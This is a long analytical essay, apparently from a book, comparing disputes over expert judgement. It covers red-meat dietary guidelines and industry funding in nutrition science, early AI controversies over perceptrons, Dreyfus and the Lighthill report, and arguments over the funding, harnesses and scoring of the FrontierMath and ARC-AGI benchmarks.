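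In October 2019 the panel suggested that adults keep eating as much red and processed meat as they already did. Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues (2019), in *Unprocessed Red Meat and Processed Meat Consumption*, called this a weak recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. They used "weak" to mean that most well-informed people would probably choose to do so, but a minority would cut down. Eleven members voted for the recommendation, and three preferred a weak recommendation to eat less.

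The reviews did find lower risks among people who ate less meat. Three fewer servings of processed meat a week went with 12 fewer cases of diabetes per 1,000 people over about eleven years. For unprocessed red meat the figure was 6. Cancer deaths were lower by 7 or 8 per 1,000 over a lifetime. The 12 cases and the relative risk of 0.78 describe the same result, because

reduction in cases = baseline risk × (1 − relative risk)

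which implies a baseline of about 55 cases per 1,000, falling to 43. A campaigner can call that a 22% reduction and a sceptic can call it about one percentage point. If the effect is real and a hundred million adults made the cut, about 1.2 million fewer would develop diabetes.

The best argument for the panel is that people deserve to know how small and uncertain the benefit is before anyone tells them to change their diet. Cohort studies have misled doctors before. They once suggested that beta-carotene protected against lung cancer, but two large trials in the 1990s found more lung cancer among smokers who took it. Johnston and colleagues point out that earlier guidelines were written with little attention to whether people would want to give up meat for such a small gain.

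Its critics' best argument is that GRADE sets a standard that dietary evidence can almost never meet. Nobody ran decades-long trials of trans fats, but cohort studies, combined with short trials showing that trans fats worsened blood cholesterol, were enough to act on. Meat has similar support, since short trials found that replacing red meat with nuts or legumes lowered cholesterol. The panel left such trials out because changes in cholesterol don't always lead to better health. It did include the Women's Health Initiative, which barely changed how much meat people ate and so provides little evidence about meat's effects.

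The panel's test of causation was also weak. It reasoned that if meat itself were harmful, studies of meat would show larger effects than studies of whole diets low in meat, and it found the reverse. But people on such diets may also eat more vegetables and less sugar, which could improve their health more than cutting meat alone, even if meat is harmful. The panel was right about the size of the benefit from eating less meat, but it dismissed meat as the cause too quickly. Much of the remaining disagreement is about values, because the panel was advising individuals while its critics were thinking about whole populations and, in some cases, the climate.

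### The campaign against publication

Critics tried to stop the papers from being published. Christine Laine, the editor of *Annals of Internal Medicine*, received about 2,000 emails in half an hour, most with the same message, according to Rubin's *Backlash Over Meat Dietary Recommendations Raises Questions About Corporate Ties to Nutrition* (2020). Four days before publication, David Katz, a doctor who heads the nonprofit True Health Initiative, sent her a letter asking her to "pre-emptively retract" the papers. The Harvard nutrition researchers Walter Willett and Frank Hu also signed the letter, as did John Sievenpiper, who had co-written one of the reviews and still agreed with it but rejected the guideline.

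The Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which promotes plant-based diets, petitioned the Federal Trade Commission and, after publication, asked Philadelphia's district attorney to investigate possible reckless endangerment. Katz compared the papers to "information terrorism", and Willett gave a talk with a slide headed "Disinformation" that named the journal, a newspaper reporter and the panel's chair. This was fairly crude boundary-work. If Laine had given in, readers would have lost the tables from which the critics drew their best arguments.

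The New York Times' *Scientist Who Discredited Meat Guidelines Didn't Report Past Food Industry Ties* reported that Bradley Johnston, the lead author, had worked on a 2016 review that questioned advice to eat less sugar and was funded by a body supported mainly by food and agriculture companies. Johnston had received that money in 2015, before the three years that the journal's disclosure form covered. He had also left out a grant from Texas A&M AgriLife for research on fats. That grant fell within the three years, and the journal published a correction that December. AgriLife told Rubin that about 1.5% of its funding came from the beef industry.

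The critics had industry funding too. Rubin found that Katz had received $731,000 in grants from Hershey and $662,000 from the egg industry's research arm, and that Hu had taken money from the California Walnut Commission. Katz called this a "confluence of interest" because he was paid to study things he already cared about, a defence Johnston could also have made. People on both sides also had a professional stake in how evidence is graded. The panel's chair, Gordon Guyatt, had helped create GRADE, while Katz and Willett had built a rival system that gave trials less weight.

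### Conflicts of interest and false results

A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to bend a result, but somebody has to check the result to learn whether they did. In the red-meat dispute, the critics did check. The Harvard Chan School's *New "guidelines" say continue red meat consumption habits, but recommendations contradict evidence* found that three of the panel's analyses largely confirmed earlier findings of harm. The two sides disagreed little about the numbers, so there was little disagreement there for Johnston's undisclosed grant to explain. The grant might have influenced how the panel interpreted the numbers, but nobody has shown that it did.

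The sugar industry's records contain better evidence of influence. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz (2016) found in archived letters that the Sugar Research Foundation had paid Harvard researchers $6,500, about $50,000 in 2016 money, for a review of diet and heart disease. The foundation set the review's objective, supplied articles and saw drafts. Its research director told one of the researchers that "this is quite what we had in mind". The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967. It did not mention the foundation's money, and the journal did not then require authors to disclose such funding. The review played down the evidence against sugar and recommended replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat.

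That recommendation has held up rather well. Qian and colleagues, two of them from the same Harvard department, still report that this replacement reduces heart disease. The dismissal of sugar has held up poorly. The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer (2018) also objected that the researchers had blamed fat before the foundation paid them, and that industry funding was normal at the time. The foundation may not have needed to change anyone's mind if it could pay respected scientists who already agreed with it to write.

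Larger comparisons can show whether funding and conclusions are correlated. Lenard Lesser and colleagues (2007) collected 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Separate groups of researchers classified the conclusions and the funding, so that knowing the sponsor could not bias how the conclusions were classified. Among the 111 articles that declared their funding, the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.6 times higher for articles funded entirely by industry than for those with no industry funding. The confidence interval was very wide, from 1.3 to 46. A later meta-analysis of eight such comparisons (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero 2016) found a much smaller difference that could have been due to chance.

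Faunalytics' *Meat Industry Influence On Nutrition Research* describes a study in which 57% of papers declaring ties to the meat industry reached favourable conclusions about meat, compared with 16% of papers declaring no conflicts. Nearly half of the papers with meat-industry funding had declared no conflict, so the real gap may be wider. Faunalytics does research for animal advocates and has its own interest in the result.

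These comparisons can't show which individual papers are wrong. Companies may pay for biased work, choose researchers who already agree with them, or fund only questions likely to have convenient answers. A reader who finds an undisclosed sponsor should trust the paper less until someone has checked it. This matters most when outsiders can't check, as with FrontierMath, a mostly secret set of mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for.

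### What the National Academy kept backstage

NutriRECS published its split vote, but the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government through committees of volunteer experts, has usually tried to present agreement. In *Science on Stage*, the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner (2000) compared three of the Academy's reports on diet: one that was very influential, one that critics largely discredited, and one that the Academy cancelled. He treats expert advice as a kind of theatre, in which committee members argue backstage, in confidence, and then publish a report that presents a single view. Because outsiders can't see the arguments, they find it hard to use them against the report. Unless someone leaks, the public learns about what happens backstage mostly from the Academy's own descriptions of its careful procedures.

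In 1983 Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined why two National Academy of Sciences reports on diet disagreed. *Toward Healthful Diets* (1980) had found no sound basis for telling Americans to change their diets to prevent cancer, but two years later another Academy committee suggested guidelines for doing so. GAO's *National Academy of Sciences' Reports On Diet And Health* (1984) attributed the disagreement largely to how much evidence each group required. The 1980 group wanted proof that a change was safe and effective. The 1982 group thought it enough that several kinds of evidence pointed the same way, the possible benefit was large and nobody had identified a risk. This is close to the later argument over GRADE, but neither Academy report included a minority statement, and the 1982 report did not explain why it disagreed with the 1980 one.

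GAO asked to see the members' declarations of possible bias and the reviewers' comments. The Academy refused, but assured the auditors that it had followed its procedures. A federal court had ruled in 1975 that the Academy's committees were exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that the Energy Department later violated through its climate group. GAO hired no outside experts of its own because it believed that anyone who knew enough would already have an opinion.

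The cancelled report would have revised the recommended nutrient allowances, which federal food programmes used to plan menus. It became known that the draft lowered some of them, and one critic warned of "less food and more hunger for millions of people". Henry Kamin, the committee's chair, asked whether scientists should give policymakers their best science or manipulate it to please them (Education Week, 1985). The Academy cancelled the report that October. Frank Press, who chaired its research council, blamed an "impasse" between the committee and its reviewers (Education Week, *Review of Diet Standards Dropped*, 1985).

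People would have learned more if the Academy had published both views, though it might have lost some authority. The IPCC takes a similar risk by publishing its reviewers' comments. But Hilgartner points out in *Enter advisers, stage left, with facts* (2000) that openness has limits, because members may have sensitive conversations elsewhere if outsiders can watch a meeting.

### The 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines

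The US departments of health and agriculture revise the Dietary Guidelines for Americans every five years. An advisory committee first reviews the science, but the departments write the guidelines and can ignore its advice. The National Academies recommended that the departments "explicitly" note any departures from that advice, according to CSPI's *National Academies review dietary guidelines process acknowledges its strong science base*.

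The committee for the 2025–2030 edition worked for two years and recommended listing beans, peas and lentils first among protein foods, ahead of meat and dairy. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. then became health secretary. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Despite 'no conflicts of interest' pledge* (2026), he promised to "toss out" authors with conflicts of interest and appoint a panel without any. He had some grounds for complaint, since the campaign group US Right to Know had reported in 2023 that nine of the committee's twenty members had ties to food, drug or weight-loss companies.

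The guidelines, published on 7 January 2026, emphasised protein, meat, cheese and milk. The administration had used a new group of reviewers, chosen through what its scientific report called "a federal contracting process based on demonstrated expertise". Marion Nestle, a nutrition scholar who has long criticised food-industry influence, counted six reviewers with financial ties to companies that had a stake in the outcome. She gave Kennedy credit for disclosing the ties but called him a hypocrite for allowing them.

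Anna Herby, a dietitian at the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, complained in DairyReporter's *Federal diet guidelines accused of bowing to Big Meat* (2026) that the administration had reversed the committee's advice. Willett still advised limiting red meat to one serving a week and dairy to one serving a day, according to the Harvard Chan School's *Despite new dietary guidelines, experts encourage limiting red meat, full fat dairy*. Each had opposed the NutriRECS guideline or belonged to a group that had, so their objections were no surprise.

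The reviewers' ties don't show that the guidelines are wrong, but the advice itself gives better grounds for doubt. It keeps the old limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat while promoting full-fat dairy and red meat, which make that limit harder to meet. Weak evidence against meat also doesn't justify promoting meat. NutriRECS, which doubted that evidence more than most, suggested only that people keep eating what they already ate.

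## Perceptrons, Dreyfus and the Lighthill report

Early disputes about AI resembled the red-meat dispute, in which the two sides accepted much the same numbers but disagreed about what they justified. Between 1958 and 1973, few people doubted that particular programs had done what their makers reported. The disputes were over whether the programs were a first step towards general intelligence, and who was competent to judge.

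### The perceptron

In July 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, showed reporters a computer that had learned in fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The US Navy paid for the work, and the New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to one day walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious. Rosenblatt suggested that such machines might explore other planets, according to *Connectionism & The Perceptron Controversy*.

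The computer was simulating a perceptron, a network of simplified neurons. The simplest perceptron has one neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight and fires if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ

where θ is a threshold. Nobody programs the weights. The machine starts with arbitrary ones and adjusts them whenever it gets an example wrong. Rosenblatt and others proved that if any weights sort the examples correctly, this procedure will find some that do.

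For some tasks no such weights exist. In "exclusive or", or XOR, the neuron must fire when exactly one input is on, which sets four conditions:

- both inputs off: 0 ≤ θ
- only the first on: w₁ > θ
- only the second on: w₂ > θ
- both on: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ must be greater than θ. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no amount of training can find weights that satisfy all four.

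Rosenblatt's larger machines had a fixed layer of detectors, each connected to a few points of an image, and a single trainable layer that combined their outputs. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to every point of the image. XOR is the two-point case of this problem. Minsky and Papert also proved that, to tell whether a figure is in one piece, the machine needs detectors that are connected to more points as the image grows.

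A second trainable layer lets a network compute XOR. One neuron fires if at least one input is on, another fires if both are, and the output is the first minus the second. Researchers in the 1960s knew this, but they had no reliable way to train the middle layer because they could not tell which earlier weights had caused a wrong answer. Minsky and Papert guessed that deeper networks would prove "sterile". They called this an intuitive judgement and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem.

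Many readers treated the guess as part of the proof. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, a student of MacKenzie's, interviewed people on both sides for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991). He argues that scientists can always read a result in more than one way, and that a dispute closes when one side has more allies and resources than the other can match. After that, the losers' position weakens over time because everyone else builds on the winners' version. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, he attributes the "official" reading of *Perceptrons*, that neural networks had reached a dead end, to the success of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols using explicit rules.

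Symbolic AI had the resources. The historian Thomas Haigh notes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competitive review. Four of the first ten winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, worked on AI, and all four, including Minsky, favoured the symbolic approach. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

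Neural networks came back in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which replaces a neuron's all-or-nothing firing with a smooth response, so that researchers can use calculus to work out how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error and which way to change it. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a network with about 60 million weights in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses about 15% of the time, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Most of the field switched to neural networks within a few years.

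Minsky and Papert's theorems are still true, but their guess about deeper networks was wrong. They were well qualified to say what one trainable layer could compute, but had little more evidence than Rosenblatt about what several layers could do. Rosenblatt lost the argument on both questions. Olazaran argues that a winning side's technical superiority is a result of the dispute closing, so it cannot be the cause. That describes the 1960s better than 2012, when the ImageNet organisers scored every entry on the same photographs and the winner's lead was too large to attribute to influential allies.

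It is less clear that the verdict delayed the field by twenty years. Rosenblatt's best-known machine had 400 light sensors and at most a few thousand adjustable connections. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that special hardware for larger networks was possible but would have been too expensive. The Navy's hopes for a conscious machine were wild in 1958, whatever happened later.

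### Hubert Dreyfus

In 1964 RAND, the think tank where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had done some of their early work on AI, hired Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, to evaluate the field. Dreyfus got the job through his brother, a computer specialist at RAND, according to Brey (2001). Paul Armer, who hired him, had expected an impartial critic. Armer held Dreyfus's paper back for a while but decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason not to publish it, according to Wikipedia's *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*.

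In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) began by checking forecasts. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. Two years before that deadline, Dreyfus reported that Newell and Simon's chess program had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had praised another program for a geometry proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus had published it around AD 300.

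Dreyfus also traced how claims became stronger as people repeated them. Newell and Simon had written that their chess program still had bugs but was "good in the opening". A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a philosophy conference that chess machines could find the textbook replies to a master's moves into the middle game. This looks like MacKenzie's certainty trough, in which people one step away from the work are the most certain about it. Simon doesn't fit the pattern, because he helped write the program and also made the boldest forecasts.

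The rest of the paper explains why progress kept stalling. A good chess player notices an undefended rook without examining every piece, because a vague awareness of the whole board, which Dreyfus called fringe consciousness, draws attention to it. He thought people could also tell what is essential to a problem, and could leave a word ambiguous until the context settled its meaning. Someone betting on a horse may need to know that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner, or that the horse is allergic to goldenrod. Nobody can list all such facts in advance. A program that tried to check them all would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers would do well only where the rules were explicit, and that they were already near their limit.

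AI researchers took Dreyfus's criticism badly. Joseph Weizenbaum, who disagreed with Dreyfus, recalled being the only one of them willing to be seen having lunch with him. Papert drafted a mocking reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which opens with "The Metaphysics of Ping-Pong". Dreyfus had partly provoked this reaction by comparing the field to alchemy and implying that Simon kept quiet about his program's failures. Papert answered the accusation about Simon in a chapter headed "Liars?"

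In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program written at MIT, and a newsletter for AI researchers ran a gleeful headline about it. Dreyfus protested that he had never said computers could not play chess. He had a point, because his statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" described the programs of 1965. But he had also argued that chess programs relying on rules of thumb would eventually reach a fundamental limit, and he was wrong about that. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by rapidly enumerating moves, which Dreyfus had called "counting out".

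Dreyfus's criticism of Simon's dates held up, as did his doubt that programmers could write common sense down as rules. His claim about digital computers was wrong, because neural networks that learn from examples now cope with ambiguous language and messy photographs while running on ordinary digital chips. Dreyfus came close to seeing this when he quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who imagined a computer in which no single component did a simple, easily described job. That describes a neural network fairly well, but Dreyfus thought it meant a machine that was not digital.

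Dreyfus's critics often dismissed him as a philosopher who did not understand computers. That was a poor objection to the first half of his paper, which compared forecasts with results. Any careful reader can do that, and Dreyfus did it better than the forecasters. It was a fairer objection to the second half, about what digital computers would never do, though the programmers did not know that either.

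### The Lighthill report

AI researchers could ignore Dreyfus because he controlled no money. In 1971 Brian Flowers, the chairman of Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), asked James Lighthill for a survey of AI to help the council decide which grants to award. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his research on fluids. Edinburgh and Sussex, the two main British centres, both wanted expensive American computers, and the council worried about the cost. According to *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025), the council said it chose an outsider to get an unbiased view. Most British experts on AI would have been judging their own grants or a rival's.

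Lighthill was less independent than he looked. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's private papers to show that the council steered him at the start. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh states flatly that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. In 1982 Lighthill wrote with satisfaction that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". This shows his opinion of Michie, but it doesn't prove that the council had planned to sideline him.

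Lighthill spent 39 days on his survey, which the SRC published with four commentaries in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided AI into advanced automation (A), computer models of the brain and nervous system (C), and a bridge between them (B), which he mostly identified with building robots. He thought A and C had achieved respectable results, though less than their researchers had promised. He saw little in B to justify the money, and he doubted that AI was a single field without it. Agar points out that Michie had drawn a very similar map in a report for the council in the 1960s, with a question mark on the bridge.

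Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. If each chess position allows about 30 moves, looking ten moves ahead means considering 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 590 trillion. Doubling the computer's speed extends the search by only about a fifth of a move. Programs avoided this problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the subject, so Lighthill expected useful specialised programs but no general ones.

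The four commentators disagreed about Lighthill's report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that Lighthill's category B should stand for basic research, with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill. So did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had moved to Edinburgh to work with Michie but valued AI as a way of studying the mind. Michie defended his laboratory and asked for better computers. For years afterwards he complained that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty.

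The BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in 1973, in which Lighthill called the general-purpose robot a mirage. Michie, the psychologist Richard Gregory and John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, argued against him. McCarthy also reviewed the report and observed that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and cited no specific papers. He objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They had, but they had not solved it, so this objection did not show that Lighthill was wrong about the problem.

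Lighthill sensibly refused to forecast beyond 2000. He was also right to doubt the researchers who had written to him predicting all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by the end of the century. He was wrong that reading handwriting was "completely out of reach", since banks were using neural networks to read cheques by the 1990s. His larger mistake was to treat slow progress as a reason to stop looking for general methods. Michie and Sutherland were right that the search was worth funding, although the methods that eventually worked owed little to Edinburgh's robots.

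### Did the report cause an AI winter?

The Lighthill report damaged AI research in Britain. Money for basic research dried up quickly, Bushell writes, and the next big national programme did not start until the 1980s. By 1982 Needham, who had supported Lighthill, was recommending more staff and better facilities for Edinburgh.

Haigh doubts that there was an international "AI winter", a collapse of funding and confidence from 1974 to 1980 that popular histories often blame on Lighthill. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership is a better measure of interest than of funding, and the few elite laboratories may well have suffered. But Lighthill's report was not the only possible cause, because in 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding research without a direct military use. An expert panel had also ended most American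 funding for machine translation in 1966, seven years before Lighthill's report.

In *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) objects to the metaphor of AI winters. Galanos argues that AI is a bundle of technologies, some of which keep improving while investors are disappointed in others, and that nothing guarantees the disappointments will recur like seasons. In a later column, Haigh dates the real winter to the end of the 1980s, when a government-funded boom in expert systems collapsed. These programs contained human knowledge about one subject, much like the chemistry program that Lighthill had singled out for praise.

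## FrontierMath, ARC-AGI and the claim of general intelligence

The ImageNet contest helped settle the argument about neural networks. Developers now announce most advances as benchmark scores, so the people who write benchmarks have become judges of AI progress. Two benchmarks are prominent in claims about human-level AI: FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that need no special knowledge. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported nearly perfect scores on both. OpenAI's president suggested that people might remember the model as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can learn and do anything a person can.

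### FrontierMath and its sponsor

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of new problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems ranged from roughly the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, to ones that could take a specialist days. Each has a definite answer, often a large number, so a program can mark it and a model can't easily guess it. Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret to keep them out of training data. At first the best models solved about 2% of them.

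On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Epoch had left OpenAI's support for the benchmark out of its original paper and acknowledged it in a footnote to the fifth update. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was funding it. This came out largely through a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

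Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms the following month. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model but needed OpenAI's permission to share the questions with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and it asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with them.

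In the nutrition disputes, critics worried that a sponsor's money might influence how researchers read their results. OpenAI's involvement went beyond funding, because it owned the FrontierMath benchmark and had most of the answers. The holdout set could not have served as a check in December either. In *bruce's Shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce pointed out that Epoch's lead mathematician had said in January that the set did not exist yet.

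OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. In *The Benchmark Trap*, the philosophers of technology Branford and Kraft (2026) conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". This goes too far, since nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its promise. But the test would not have been blind even if OpenAI kept it. A company that holds the answers can try several versions of a model on the problems and keep the best one, which inflates the score without any training on the problems.

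A holdout set can catch a large inflation of this kind but not a small one. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems, the standard error of its score on 50 of them is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.06

so luck alone could easily move the score by 12 percentage points in either direction.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the newly released version of o3 on FrontierMath, and it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested several reasons why this was lower than the result OpenAI had announced in December 2024. OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better supporting software, and it had used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. OpenAI had said in December that its result came from "aggressive" computing settings. The model had also changed. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, had measured 75.7% when it tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, but the released version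 scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI confirmed that the two were different models. It had tuned the released one for speed and everyday use.

OpenAI's score could exceed Epoch's without any cheating, because OpenAI had tested a model that customers never got, under conditions most of them could not have afforded. Readers who took 25.2% as a fact about "o3" were still misled. Epoch looks more credible after the episode because it published a figure less than half its sponsor's.

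FrontierMath can now measure little further progress in the most capable models. OpenAI later paid for harder problems, and its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on Tier 4, the hardest set.

### ARC-AGI and its verifiers

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He argued that other benchmarks measured skill, and that skill alone reveals little about intelligence because a developer with enough training data can give a program almost any particular skill.

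Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, perhaps by filling every enclosed shape with red, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten untrained members of the public tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them solved. Some people can therefore solve each puzzle, but a typical person would not solve them all.

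ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions they take compared with a human baseline, which ARC Prize set by testing about 500 members of the public. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it excludes people who gave up.

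ARC Prize now certifies scores as well as making tests. Developers want its badge, which it awards only for scores on its hidden puzzles. To test a company's model, ARC Prize has to send those puzzles to the company's servers. Under its testing policy, it requires the company to delete the data afterwards, and it concedes that some may leak over time. It watches for leaks by comparing scores on public and hidden puzzles. Staff with a stake in a company must stay out of decisions about testing that company's models.

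These rules are much stricter than Epoch's were in 2024, but they still leave ARC Prize dependent on the companies it judges. In November 2025 ARC Prize announced that five AI labs had become donors, though it says donors have no influence over testing. An independent academic panel reviews the policy but not every result. The policy also caps each test run at $10,000, yet every GPT-6 Astra run in ARC Prize's published table cost more than $17,000, and the most expensive cost almost $50,000.

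The scores rose faster than many people expected. The 2025 forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* counted the result as evidence against AGI arriving very soon. By the end of that year, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The winner of its open competition, in which entrants have much less computing power, had reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the competition's winner reached 91.25% in December 2026.

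On ARC-AGI-3, progress took months:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.4% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | About 80% | Not reported |

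### One model, two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. It scored 70.3% with a different harness, the program a model needs in order to play the benchmark's games. The harness shows the model the screen, passes on its moves and controls how much of the game's history it can see.

The argument over this program began in July, when OpenAI wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low scores to the standard setup. After every move, the program discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the program also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and had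 older material summarised instead of deleted, which is called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that using a single setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But by September it had added an adapted setup, in which models can use their developers' own memory features, and it now publishes both scores. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it kept the standard setup because it supplies all the information a player needs and lets the model write notes to itself. Deciding what to write down is part of the task, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do this.

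Another reason to prefer the standard score is that good software can apparently lift a weaker model to the top of the scale. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that its harness raised Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. Strands is advertising its product, and its harness may do more than preserve memory. Still, if most good models score close to 100% with help, those scores don't show which model is better. Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about 20 points in the standard setup and by 2.5 in the adapted one.

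The best argument for the adapted score is that ARC-AGI-3 compares AI with people, and the human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and machines the same way as far as it can. The adapted setup preserves the model's own reasoning, as OpenAI does in the products it sells. In a third setup, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run code, a much bigger concession than letting it keep its reasoning, and sensibly described those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

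ARC Prize's results also contain an oddity that supports OpenAI. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored higher when set not to reason (35.2%) than when set to reason a little (17.5%). A likely explanation is that a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible notes, which the program keeps. In the adapted setup, every score was between 96.7% and 99.9%, regardless of the amount of reasoning. The standard score seems to depend partly on where a model does its reasoning, which has little to do with the quality of that reasoning.

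The adapted score better measures whether an AI system can match people at these games, while the standard score is more useful for ranking models. The adapted score is also more useful for judging how a model could be misused, because a capable user would keep the model's reasoning.

This resembles the experimenters' regress, since OpenAI began from the belief that its model had the ability and looked for a setup that would bring it out. But OpenAI could also cite evidence from outside the dispute, since Sol had finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* and the settings were the ones OpenAI already used in its products.

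Mixing the two kinds of score is harder to defend. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, achieved with a harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard setup. The exaggeration was unnecessary, since the rise on the standard setup alone, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was already enormous.

### GPT-6 Astra as the first AGI

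Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the launch that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Live Science quoted him under a much firmer headline, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Claims about early chess programs had grown stronger in the same way.

Brockman's claim is hard to assess against OpenAI's own definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI reported no score for GPT-6 Astra on GDPval, its benchmark for professional work, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. The launch announcement does include other evidence about work, such as a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer tasks. That score was higher than its predecessor's but far below the model's scores in mathematics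 and puzzles.

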